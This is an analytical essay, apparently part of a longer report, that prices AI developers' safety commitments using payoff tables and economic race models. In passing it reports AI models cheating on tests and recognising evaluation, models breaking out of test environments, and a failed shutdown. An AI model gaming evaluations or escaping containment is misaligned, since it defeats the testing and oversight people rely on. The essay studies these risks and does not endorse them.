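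Outside testers may also find a fault that the lab missed. If there is a 5% chance of this and the lab's rules would then require a month's delay, the expected cost is $46m. This cost should be counted only once, under the promise to withhold unsafe models. But it gives the lab a much stronger financial reason to restrict testers than their fees do, unless the fault would have cost the lab more after release than the delay would.

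### Late and missing reports

When Nolan and Kahn asked about the missing report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google told them on 2 April 2025 that one was "forthcoming". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on 16 April, about three weeks after the model. It was six pages long, according to Fortune, and Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest it had broken its commitments. Google said a fuller technical report would follow once the final version was generally available. In the card, Google also promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". When Google revised the card on 9 May, it left that sentence out of the introduction.

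Google probably wasn't trying to save staff time, since it wrote the card anyway. Secrecy might explain why the card was so short, but not why it was late, because publishing it in April revealed the same information as publishing it in March would have. Google most likely saved days by not holding the release until the card was ready. Delaying a release by three weeks would cost the example lab about $0.66bn.

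However, Google could have avoided the choice by writing the card while it ran the tests. Keeping the promise would then have required only staff time. It became expensive only because the model was ready before the card. Neglect could also explain the lapse, if nobody at Google treated the card as a condition of release. OpenAI's report on Deep Research, which appeared weeks after the product, fits either explanation.

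OpenAI published no report with GPT-4.1 in April 2025, on the grounds that it wasn't obliged to. According to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, OpenAI had published reports for its earlier fine-tuned models (versions of an existing model with further training). When asked about the change, OpenAI pointed to its new framework, which focuses on models that might reach a dangerous level of ability not covered by an existing report. It also cited a 2023 statement that it would prioritize safety testing for models more powerful than any in the industry.

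The White House commitment partly supports OpenAI's position, because it covers only major releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, accepted that people could disagree about whether fine-tuned models need testing, but wanted the company to say more clearly that it had dropped an earlier commitment.

OpenAI explained its decision as a matter of where to concentrate its testing, so it most likely saved staff time and some computing power. It may also have avoided a delay of days if the tests would have finished late. Another possible benefit was keeping unfavorable results secret. SplxAI, a company that tests AI models for security flaws, ran more than 1,000 simulated cases and found GPT-4.1 three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow intentional misuse. A report might have had to include similar results, but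 there is no evidence that OpenAI knew of them.

Fines are too small to change these incentives much. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says that New York will begin enforcing its law in January 2027, with penalties of at most $1m per violation. If the example lab's report were three days late, releasing the model without it would save $99m and risk a $1m fine. The law would deter the lab only if customers, investors or courts added a much larger penalty.

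### Less time for outside testers

The evidence that developers have shortened safety testing is thinner for 2025 than for 2026. CyberScoop mentions reports from April 2025 that OpenAI was spending less time testing new models, but gives no figures. In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks.

Testers have an interest in asking for more time, but also a reason not to complain, because companies give them access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers "have to stay on their good side". Chan also said models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when someone is evaluating them, so testers probably need more time than before.

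Shortening outside testing saves little in fees or staff, and testers still see the unreleased model. The likely benefit is again an earlier release. Cutting testing from three weeks to five days would gain the example lab about $0.5bn if testing determined the release date, but almost nothing if other preparations took three weeks anyway. A short gap between the end of testing and the release suggests that testing may have determined the date. SecureBio delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra four days before the release, so outside testing was probably one of the last steps, though it didn't necessarily set the date.

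Developers could make short testing periods more useful at little cost by raising the usage caps on testers' shared connections. An extra $1m of computing power for testers costs the example lab about as much as 45 minutes of delay. The extra computing power wouldn't help with work that depends on people, such as reading the model's answers closely or designing new tests after a surprising result.

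Shortening outside testing often breaks no promise. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks. METR found that nine of the twelve safety policies specify when or how often the company will evaluate its models, but a company can keep a promise to test before release by testing for two days. A record of breaches may therefore not show that a developer has cut testing from weeks to days. A promise to give outside testers at least three weeks with the final model would be easy to check, but it could cost the example lab up to $0.66bn per release.

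## How the cost depends on what competitors do

Under calendar decay, a promise that delays release by one month costs the example lab $0.92bn if the lab waits alone, because rivals keep releasing better models in the meantime. If every rival waits for the same month, the lab's model earns the same amount a month later, and the delay costs about $0.05bn in interest.

Many real cases fall between a lab delaying alone and the whole industry delaying together. If the rivals who cause three quarters of the decay also wait and the others carry on, a month's delay costs the lab about $0.28bn. The gap between delaying alone and delaying together is widest when the delay pushes back every later model. A lab that falls a month behind permanently loses about $28bn if it is alone, but about $1.4bn if the whole industry slips by a month too.

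Part of this saving is a loss to customers, who could buy a better model from another lab if only one lab waited, but can't when all of them wait.

### A payoff table for two developers

Suppose the example lab and one rival of the same size have each promised to hold back a new model for a month while outsiders test it. If only one keeps its promise, it loses $0.92bn and the other gains $0.40bn from customers who switch. An accident with an untested model would frighten customers away from both companies, so each untested release costs each company an expected $0.20bn. A company that breaks its promise also expects to lose $0.30bn through lawsuits and departing staff. The $0.40bn, $0.20bn and $0.30bn figures are assumptions.

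| Lab's result, then rival's, $bn | Rival keeps its promise | Rival breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Lab keeps its promise | −0.05, −0.05 | −1.12, −0.10 |
| Lab breaks its promise | −0.10, −1.12 | −0.70, −0.70 |

If the rival keeps its promise, the lab does slightly better by keeping its own. If the rival breaks its promise, the lab loses $1.12bn by waiting and $0.70bn by releasing, so it releases. Whether both companies keep their promises or both break them, neither can gain by changing its decision alone, but each would be $0.65bn better off if both kept them.

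The result depends on the deterrent, which here means the accident losses a lab would bring on itself by releasing early, plus the penalty. In the table it is $0.50bn. Before counting the deterrent, a lab gains $0.45bn by breaking its promise if the rival keeps to it, and $0.92bn if the rival doesn't. This gives three cases:

- If the deterrent is below $0.45bn, both companies break their promises.
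- If it is between $0.45bn and $0.92bn, either outcome is stable.
- If it is above $0.92bn, both keep their promises.

When the deterrent is weak, two companies can both break their promise to wait and end up worse off than if both had kept it. With accident losses of $0.10bn per release and no penalty, each loses $0.20bn if both release and $0.05bn if both wait, but each still does better by releasing, whatever the other does. California's maximum fine of $1m is too small to change that. Any lasting advantage from a lead makes breaking the promise more attractive, so the deterrent has to be larger.

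*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) derives the same three cases from a model in which two firms adjust their speed continuously. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. Whenever the more capable firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. If the effective risk of disaster is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms can't sustain joint restraint. Between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and restraint are stable. Above (1 − *g*)*α*, restraint is still stable but permanent racing is not.

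In one of their examples, the two limits are 0.5 and 1, and the risk is 0.9. If the rival always races, a leader that slows down ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced. That small loss is enough to keep a profit-maximising leader racing.

### Why a shared danger may not deter anyone

In the payoff table, a lab that releases early adds to the danger. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers a race in which waiting doesn't reduce it. Two developers compete to deploy a system worth *V* to whoever is first. Deployment costs *I*, the system is safe with probability *π*, and a failure costs each developer *D*. If the second developer gets nothing, then:

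*leader's value = πV − (1 − π)D − I*

*follower's value = −(1 − π)D*

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a developer compares leading with following. Suppose *I* is $10bn, *π* is 80% and *D* is $200bn. Leading beats following once *V* passes $12.5bn, but deployment has an expected loss until *V* reaches $62.5bn. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". Doubling the cost of a disaster raises the upper limit to $112.5bn and leaves the lower one unchanged.

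A developer that considers itself safer than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it thinks the rival's system would be safe only 70% of the time, deploying first avoids an extra $20bn of expected losses, which Tan calls a "saviour premium". Sharing the prize reduces the incentive to hurry. With these figures, the suicide region disappears if the follower receives about 44% of the value.

The size of the disaster cancels out only if, when one developer holds back, the other deploys immediately and with the same risk. If one developer's restraint gave both more time for testing, the size would matter again. Tan's result therefore applies best to the last days of a race that nobody expects to stop. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find another way a race can harm its participants. Above a critical number of firms, all of them race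 even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs choosing how much computing power to use for capability research. A catastrophe at any one of them ruins all three, so each lab takes some of the danger into account, but only a third of what its own speed adds. Arriving earlier also improves its chance of winning a commercial prize worth half of the industry's value. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if that lowers the cumulative hazard, Gan's measure of total danger, by at least 0.083. Competition for the prize accounts for 0.075 of this. Under a common rule that slows all three labs, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough.

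That 33-fold difference arises partly because Gan set the strength of the competition so that racing labs would use half their computing power for capability research. It also depends on an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If that chance is 25%, the racing lab's requirement is only about seven times the common rule's.

Gan's comparison of restraint by one lab with restraint by all three is more useful for estimating the cost of a commitment. If one lab almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three almost stop, it falls to 6%. A lab that acts unilaterally bears the full cost of doing so and achieves 27% of the risk reduction that all three would achieve together.

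### How rivals affect the release date

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models how two competing firms choose a release date. Each firm's model improves the longer it waits, with diminishing returns, and the first to release gets more than half of the market. In Qi's worked example, each month of waiting closes about a tenth of the remaining gap to a perfect model, and interest is 10% a year. A firm without competitors would release after about 26 months. With two firms, if the first to release gets 55% of the market, the first release comes after 11 months. This falls to seven and a half months if the share is 60%, and to four months if it is 70%.

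The model probably exaggerates this effect, because in it a firm that releases a day early gains as much market share as one that releases a year early. Real customers don't all choose on the first day, and many buy from more than one developer.

Qi also finds that a compulsory waiting period can backfire. If developers must wait between declaring a model finished and releasing it, and can't improve it in the meantime, they declare it finished earlier, so the public gets a less developed model on the same date. A shared promise to give outside testers three weeks with the final model could have this effect, unless developers may repair the faults that testers find.

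### Whether a larger lead makes caution cheaper

Models differ on whether the cost of safety depends on what competitors do. It does most clearly in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), where each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and it avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. Enmity runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind a rival winning, to 1, when it considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

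For example, with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to reduce its own safety below 0.3. The runner-up values the leader's success half as much as its own, so a 30% chance of succeeding itself is no better to it than a 60% chance of the leader succeeding. It therefore doesn't try to overtake. With the same enmity but a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety level can be no higher than 0.2.

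*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. The safety tax is how much harder safety becomes to achieve as performance improves. In numerical solutions, making computing power cheap enough for one developer pushes the risk of disaster towards zero, because its rivals can no longer compete and it is free to be careful. But a modest discount makes disaster more likely unless the safety tax is low. When the tax is low, widening the gap between developers can also push the weaker one to put less into safety.

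Lower prices for everyone can reduce safety too. Suppose performance and safety both rise with the square root of the computing power used for them, and each 1% gain in performance lowers safety by 1.5%. If lower prices lead a developer to double the computing power it uses for each, its odds of avoiding disaster fall by 16%.

Two models of races between states support the view that close rivals are dangerous. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024), states compete less when they discover they are far apart, and cut safety drastically when they discover they are close. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a weak laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

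In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a leader that pauses lets its rival catch up, so a leader with a larger lead has more to lose. The follower keeps racing partly because falling further behind would make the leader less willing to wait. In Gan's model, a lead helps only slightly. A lab a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other would still require a reduction of about 0.07 for each month of delay, by the same formula that gives 0.083 for three evenly matched labs.

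Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what a lead is worth. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams want only to finish first, so they can use any lead beyond what they need to win for safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms earn money from their lead every day, and AI developers are more like these firms. If the example lab is so far ahead that its new model adds $2bn a month instead of $1bn, a one-month delay costs $1.84bn before release, but the delay doesn't threaten its lead, so it may lose no lead premium. For a lab only a month ahead, the total was $1.04bn if being first has little lasting value and $3.10bn if it has a lot. A large lead therefore makes caution cheaper only if first-mover advantages are strong, and the evidence on AI customers suggests that they are usually weak.

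### Promises with an exit clause

Some developers have made their promises depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's October 2024 policy contained a similar clause in a footnote, so even its promise to pause was never unconditional.

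In February 2026 Anthropic went further and removed that promise, which had applied whenever its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. Qi reports that chief scientist Jared Kaplan explained that unilateral restraint "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals kept advancing. According to TIME, the new policy promises a delay only if Anthropic's leaders believe both that the company is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

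There are good reasons for such conditions. A lab that waits alone loses the most and does not remove the risks its rivals create. It may also break an unconditional promise when the cost becomes clear, whereas it might keep a conditional one. The threat to resume racing can also help keep labs in an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms continue to hold back in the middle range of risk because each knows that if it cheats, the other will race. However, Kaplan's claim is too strong when judged by Gan's model, in which one lab's restraint removes 18 percentage points of risk.

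The argument against such a condition is that it cancels the commitment when keeping it would be expensive. A developer whose clause takes effect whenever waiting would cost more than $50 million, for example, has promised very little. Rivals are usually releasing something, and the developer decides whether their safeguards are comparable or whether it is ahead of them. If several developers have such clauses, one careless competitor can free them all from their commitments.

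The wording of the promise affects which of these arguments is stronger. A developer can promise to wait unless a rival races, or promise to wait once its rivals have agreed to. In the middle range of the payoff table, where waiting and racing are both stable outcomes, developers start out waiting under the first wording and racing under the second. Two developers using the second wording could keep racing indefinitely even though each is willing to wait. Anthropic's new condition differs from both because it depends on the company's position in the race. A developer that falls behind is free of the promise even if its rivals are being careful.

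To use an exit clause, a developer also has to know what its rivals are doing. Anthropic used Claude Mythos internally for 105 days before the public could use a version of it. Fudenberg and Koh show that such hidden progress can make restraint unsustainable when risk is in the middle range, because a cheater builds a lead before anyone can respond. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay before rivals find out.

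Armstrong and colleagues find that the risk of disaster can rise when teams know each other's capability. In their model, with two teams at maximum enmity and precautions that matter as much as the full range of capability, the risk is 50% if nobody knows anyone's capability and 67% if everybody knows everyone's. But the teams choose a safety level only once, so they can't use what they know to punish a cheater. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms for which stopping is permanent, and find that a firm able to see quickly that its rival has stopped may prefer to keep going and wait for the rival to stop first.

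### The 2026 proposals for a common pace

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei said he would too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In September, Amodei called for developers to slow down so that safety research and institutions could catch up, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had already signed a letter asking the American government to help develop the tools for a slowdown.

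On 29 September, six companies signed the first agreement to follow, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit the speed of development. Gan points out that each lab still gains as much as before from speeding up. Even if the audits led every lab to raise safety's share of computing power from 5% to 25%, the risk in Gan's model would fall only from 75% to 54%, because the labs would also race faster.

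The November proposals did concern speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to The Next Web, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit.

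If a wait like Amodei's put every later release of the example lab two months behind, the lab would lose about $52bn by waiting alone, but only $2.8bn if all its rivals waited too. The wait would also slow the use of models to build their successors, which is central to Anthropic's business plan. Anthropic therefore has a strong commercial reason to want such a rule to cover every company.

A low shared cost also gives developers a reason to agree on delays that do little for safety. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Gan thinks it makes sense to distinguish standards for safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that exempting those standards from competition law would be harmless.

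If a rule covered only American companies, they would lose some sales to foreign models while they waited, so their cost would lie between the shared and unilateral figures. Gan cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. By that estimate, American companies would keep their lead if they waited two or three months.

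### Pricing a conditional commitment

To price a promise whose cost depends on rivals, an analyst can estimate the cost in each scenario and weight it by its probability. The probabilities may themselves depend on what the lab does. Let *q*₁ be the chance that rivals wait if the lab waits, and *q*₀ the chance that they wait if the lab releases. With the figures from the payoff table, leaving out accidents and penalties, the expected cost of a one-month wait in billions of dollars is:

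*expected cost = 0.05q₁ + 0.92(1 − q₁) + 0.40q₀*

The last term is the gain that the lab gives up by not releasing while its rivals wait.

| How rivals behave | *q*₁ | *q*₀ | Expected cost, $bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| They always release | 0% | 0% | 0.92 |
| They always wait | 100% | 100% | 0.45 |
| They copy the lab | 100% | 0% | 0.05 |
| They ignore the lab and sometimes wait | 30% | 30% | 0.78 |
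| The lab influences them | 60% | 10% | 0.44 |

A delay costs the lab only $0.05bn if rivals wait *because* the lab does. If they would have waited anyway, the lab gives up a chance to sell without competition, and the delay costs it $0.45bn.

Influence also reduces accident losses. In the last row, waiting saves the lab the $0.20bn in accident losses from its own untested release. It also makes rivals 50 percentage points more likely to wait, which saves another $0.10bn. The net cost is $0.14bn, compared with $0.58bn in the row above, where the lab has no influence.

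An exit clause can make the promise less costly, but it can also cut testing short. Suppose rivals wait 30% of the time, whatever the lab does. Without a clause, the promise costs $0.78bn before accident losses. If the clause lets the lab release as soon as a rival does, the cost falls to about $0.14bn, but the lab completes its month of testing only 30% of the time. If the lab needs two weeks to confirm the rival's release, the cost is $0.47bn. The cost therefore depends on how much proof the clause requires as well as how likely it is to apply.

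A lab's influence on its rivals is the hardest part to estimate, and it can be negative. In Gan's main scenario, rivals respond to a large slowdown by one lab but not to a slight one. With a smaller prize, they would speed up after a slight slowdown. If the lab's waiting lowered the chance of rivals waiting from 30% to 20%, the promise would cost $0.87bn.

The estimate should also use the probabilities that apply once something has triggered the promise. A fault in one lab's model may well appear in others, which makes rivals more likely to wait then. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic cut back training after their models had broken out of test environments. To the extent that the two slowdowns overlapped, each probably cost less than if the other company had not slowed down.

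## Ranking commitments by cost

The example lab's costs range from under a million dollars to several billion. The table lists a low and a high figure for each commitment, and its last column gives the assumption that accounts for the difference between them.

| Commitment | Low, $m | High, $m | What separates the two figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety report on time | 2 | 660 | Whether staff finish it with the model or three weeks later |
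| Give outside testers three more days | 1 | 100 | Whether other release work takes those days anyway |
| Delay a finished model by a month | 46 | 920 | Whether rivals wait too |
| Pause a quarter of capability research for two weeks | 50 | 250 | Whether 80% of the chips do other useful work, or none |
| Monitor $0.8bn a month of research computing for a year | 1,900 | 6,300 | Whether the lab can rent more chips at the usual price or has to take them from customers |
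| Refuse customers who bring in 2% of revenue, for a year | 0 | 1,000 | Whether other customers will buy the capacity at the same price |
| Withhold a finished model for six months | 270 | 3,730 | Whether rivals wait too |

The cost estimates for late releases leave out the lead premium. If a lab lost its whole lead because of a month's delay, the premium would add between $120m and $2,180m to the cost of that delay.

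Monitoring ranks as the most expensive commitment because it runs all year. Both figures assume that the lab would do no monitoring without the promise, so they would halve if it would do half of the monitoring anyway. They also depend on how much research the lab monitors. If it could confine monitoring to the riskiest 1% of that research, as *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* suggests for expensive safeguards, the low figure would fall to $19m a year.

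The 2% share in the refusal entry is invented, and a real one may be larger. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports that these customers had broken the company's usage policies or commercial terms. Sacra's *Anthropic* puts revenue for the same period, the first nine months of 2026, at $33.2bn, so the flagged customers paid $1.7bn to $2.3bn. The same share of the example lab's revenue would be worth $2.5bn to $3.5bn of contribution a year. That overstates the cost of a safety promise, because some commercial terms have nothing to do with safety and some customers would rather change their behaviour than lose access.

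### Putting the entries in the same units

Monitoring goes on all year, a report is due with every release, and a pause may never happen. An analyst can compare the yearly costs of these commitments by multiplying what each one costs each time by how many times it is expected to occur in a year. The frequencies below are assumptions, except for the example lab's three releases a year.

| Commitment | Occasions a year | Expected cost, $m a year |
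|---|---|---|
| Report on time | 3, of which one is late in the high case | 5–660 |
| Three days for testers | 3 | 3–300 |
| One-month delay | 0.25 | 11–230 |
| Two-week pause | 0.5 | 25–125 |
| Monitoring | Continuous | 1,900–6,300 |
| Refusing customers | Continuous | 0–1,000 |
| Six months' withholding | 0.05 | 13–190 |

On this basis, giving testers three days could cost a lab more than promising to withhold a dangerous model for six months. The yearly figures matter when a lab is making or withdrawing a promise. Once something triggers the promise to withhold, the figures in the first table apply, and the lab faces a loss of up to $3.7bn rather than a 5% chance of that loss.

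A year is a short horizon by government standards. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British guide to appraising public spending, uses ten years for regulations. But Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was more than seven times its revenue in all of 2025, so a ten-year estimate for a company like that would mostly reflect a guess about its growth.

Losses at developers of different sizes are easier to compare in days of contribution than in dollars. The example lab's contribution is about $140m a day, so a month's delay costs it between a third of a day and 6.6 days of contribution, and a year of monitoring costs it 14 to 45 days.

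The same conversion works roughly for real companies. Anthropic spent $9.9bn on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If at least 73% of that went to uses other than serving paying customers, as Gan calculated for the first half of the year, Anthropic's contribution was at least $14.3bn, or $155m a day. OpenAI's was about $72m a day if it still kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue, as in 2025. A $100m loss would therefore equal about two thirds of a day's contribution for Anthropic and 1.4 days' for OpenAI.

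Measuring cost in days of contribution also removes one source of error. In dollars, the estimated cost of GPT-6.1 Astra's delay depended on an assumed contribution of 84 cents per dollar of revenue. That assumption cancels out in days, as long as the lost sales were about as profitable as the rest. The delay lasted 17 days and the model would have added 5% to revenue, so the cost is 17 × 5%, or 0.85 days. The analyst must use the contribution at the time of the event, since Anthropic's daily revenue was 3.5 times as high in the third quarter as in the first.

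Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* uses a different unit, the percentage by which a safety measure slows the developer's progress. If the example lab takes all the chips for monitoring from capability research, that research loses 8% of its computing power. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, the loss slows research by 4%, or 15 days a year. The two-week pause sets capability research back by about two days. This unit is useful for comparing effects on the race between labs, but it leaves out lost sales, since delaying a release or refusing a customer need not slow research at all.

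### Counting each loss once

Several entries describe the same money from different sides, and adding them up without care would exaggerate the total. Five rules prevent most of the errors:

- Price a pause either by the computing power it wastes or by the delay it causes to later models. Pausing a quarter of capability research for two weeks wastes up to $250m of computing power. If the only effect is that the next model comes out two days late, the loss is $62m. If every later model is two days late, it is $1.9bn.
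- Put sales lost before the release under the delay and sales lost afterwards under the lead premium. If a pause caused the delay, the premium still goes in only once.
- Add up the days before pricing them. Six months' withholding and a further month's delay cost $4.65bn if priced separately, but a seven-month delay costs $4.1bn, because the model would have earned less in the last month than in the first.
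- Credit freed chips to one entry. If the lab refuses some customers and uses their chips for monitoring, the saving reduces the cost of the refusal or the cost of monitoring.
- Leave out money the lab has already spent. HM Treasury gives officials this rule for sunk costs, but tells them to count what the resources could still earn in another use. The cost of training a withheld model therefore stays out, while the work that idle chips could have done goes in.

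The costs in a total also have to be possible at the same time. The yearly costs add up to $2.0bn using every low figure and $8.8bn using every high one. But the high figures for monitoring and for refusing customers can't both apply, because the first assumes that chips are scarce and customers want more of them, while the second assumes that nobody wants the chips the refused customers would have used.

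If chips are plentiful, monitoring costs $1.9bn and the refusal $1.0bn. If chips are scarce and new customers pay half as much for them as existing customers do, monitoring costs $6.3bn and the refusal $0.6bn. The total for all seven commitments is then between $3.0bn and $8.4bn, or 6–17% of the lab's yearly contribution.

### Ranking when the ranges overlap

The safest rule is to rank one commitment as costlier than another only if its low estimate is above the other's high estimate. Rising (2021), in *Uncertainty in Ranking*, shows that such comparisons produce a partial order, in which some pairs are ranked and others aren't. The number of complete rankings that fit the partial order measures how uncertain the ranking is.

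In the first table, the rule settles only 7 of the 21 pairs. It ranks monitoring as costlier than everything except six months' withholding, and withholding as costlier than the three days for testers and (narrowly) the two-week pause. Of the 5,040 possible rankings of the seven commitments, 360 are consistent with these results.

This rule leaves out some comparisons that the analyst can make even when ranges overlap. The range for a month's delay overlaps with the range for six months' withholding only because the lab's rivals might wait in one case and carry on in the other. If they behave the same way in both, withholding for six months always costs more than a month's delay. For the same reason, a month's delay always costs more than giving testers three days or a report that is three weeks late. Adding these comparisons leaves at most 88 possible rankings. In the next table, 1 is the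 most costly.

| Commitment | Possible ranks, each range taken separately | Possible ranks, same assumption about rivals throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| Six months' withholding | 1–5 | 1–3 |
| One-month delay | 2–7 | 3–5 |
| Refusing customers | 2–7 | 2–7 |
| Two-week pause | 3–7 | 3–7 |
| Report on time | 2–7 | 4–7 |
| Three days for testers | 3–7 | 4–7 |

Statisticians recommend similar ranges for league tables. *csranks* (2024), a paper on software for calculating them, uses results from PISA, an international school test, to place the United Kingdom's true rank in mathematics between 7 and 23, with a probability of about 95%. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) warns that people who ignore such uncertainty may choose a college because of random variation in a survey.

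Those methods deal with sampling error. But the ranges for the example lab come from assumptions, so they have no confidence level such as 95%. An analyst who wants probabilities can run a simulation. Each run draws a value for every uncertain input, such as the price of extra chips or whether rivals wait, then calculates all seven costs from that same set of values and ranks them. After several thousand runs, the analyst can report the range of ranks each commitment held in 90% of them. Drawing the inputs separately for each commitment would bring back the impossible combinations. The probabilities will still be no more reliable than the analyst's guesses about the inputs.

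### A pause compared with a delay

It is hard to tell from the first table whether a two-week pause costs more than a one-month delay. Priced by computing power, the pause costs at most $250m. The delay costs more than that unless rivals are at least 77% likely to wait too.

If rivals carry on, the one-month delay very likely costs the lab more than the pause. The pause could cost more, at $1.9bn, if it put every later model two days behind, but a lab can probably make up two days before its losses match the cost of the delay. Each late model costs it $62m, so about 15 models in a row, or five years of releases, would have to be late before the pause cost as much as the delay. Discounting later losses at 10% a year raises that to about 20 models.

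If rivals wait in both cases, a pause that delays every later model costs $87m and the one-month delay costs $46m. Both figures are about a twentieth of what they were, and the permanent setback is still about twice as expensive as the delay. Other entries that depend on a release date move in the same way:

| Loss from a late release, $m | Rivals carry on | Rivals wait too |
|---|---|---|
| Three days for testers | 100 | 5 |
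| Report three weeks late | 660 | 34 |
| One-month delay | 920 | 46 |
| Pause that puts every later model two days behind | 1,900 | 87 |
| Six months' withholding | 3,730 | 270 |

The costs of monitoring and of refusing customers should depend much less on what rivals do. The lab pays for its monitoring chips either way, and it loses a refused customer's revenue even if every other lab refuses that customer too. So the assumption about rivals hardly affects how late releases rank against each other, but it can move all of them from above the other commitments to below them. Withholding a model for six months costs about twice the low estimate for a year of monitoring if rivals carry on, but only a seventh of that estimate if they wait.

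Anthropic's position on slowing down fits this pattern. As Mowshowitz reads its prospectus, the company will admit outside evaluators regardless of what its rivals do, but wants the rest of its plan to apply to the whole industry. Unlike slowing down, admitting evaluators costs little even if rivals don't do the same.

### Cost and importance

Ranking commitments by cost does not rank them by importance. Suppose that, to avoid a failed shutdown like OpenAI's in September 2026, the example lab promises to rehearse an emergency stop for an hour every month, on a run that uses a quarter of its capability computing. The rehearsals would cost about $8m a year, which is less than the contribution the lab earns in an hour and a half. But the commitment is important, because most of the lab's other safeguards are of little use if it can't stop a dangerous run.

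The lab could also promise to wait a month before releasing each finished model, without testing or improving it during that time. If rivals didn't do the same, this would cost the lab $2.8bn a year, more than 300 times as much as the rehearsals, and would do very little for safety.

The best survey evidence also suggests that some of the cheapest commitments are among the most useful. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 measures. The three that stood out were reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, outside audits before release, and risk assessments before release. The experts thought less of rules on how much to spend on safety relative to capabilities, unless somebody independent oversaw the spending. In the example lab's table, reports and outside testers are among the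 cheapest items, and computing power for monitoring is the most expensive.

The survey doesn't show that cheap measures give the best value, though. It measured what experts believed would work, and Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that it did not fully consider costs. Its measures also don't exactly match the example lab's commitments. For example, an audit by outsiders with full access is a much bigger undertaking than giving testers three more days.

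Rating such measures one at a time is also a problem because the value of one can depend on another. HM Treasury gives the example of a railway extension made up of stations, track and signals. The signals have no value without the track, so officials should not try to assign them a share of the railway's benefits. Similarly, much of the value of outside tests comes from the possibility that the lab will withhold a model that fails, and a promise to withhold dangerous models is worth little if nobody checks for danger. An analyst can price the two promises separately, as long as no day of delay is counted twice, but should judge their importance together.

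A ranking by value for money would divide the safety gained by the cost. Gan's model comes closest to providing the numbers. In its main scenario, shifting computing power from customers to safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Customers lose 11.5% of their services over 18 months, equivalent to about two months of average service. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25% instead, the same sacrifice lowers it to 14%, a reduction of 11 percentage points instead of 24. Two analysts who agree on every cost could therefore still disagree about value by a factor of about two. Both results are based on judgments about risk, not measurements.

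Even HM Treasury, which has better data, says in its *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) that it does not simply rank projects with different objectives by their ratio of benefits to costs. Safety commitments also have different objectives, since refusing a dangerous customer prevents misuse while monitoring a training run mainly guards against harm from the model itself.

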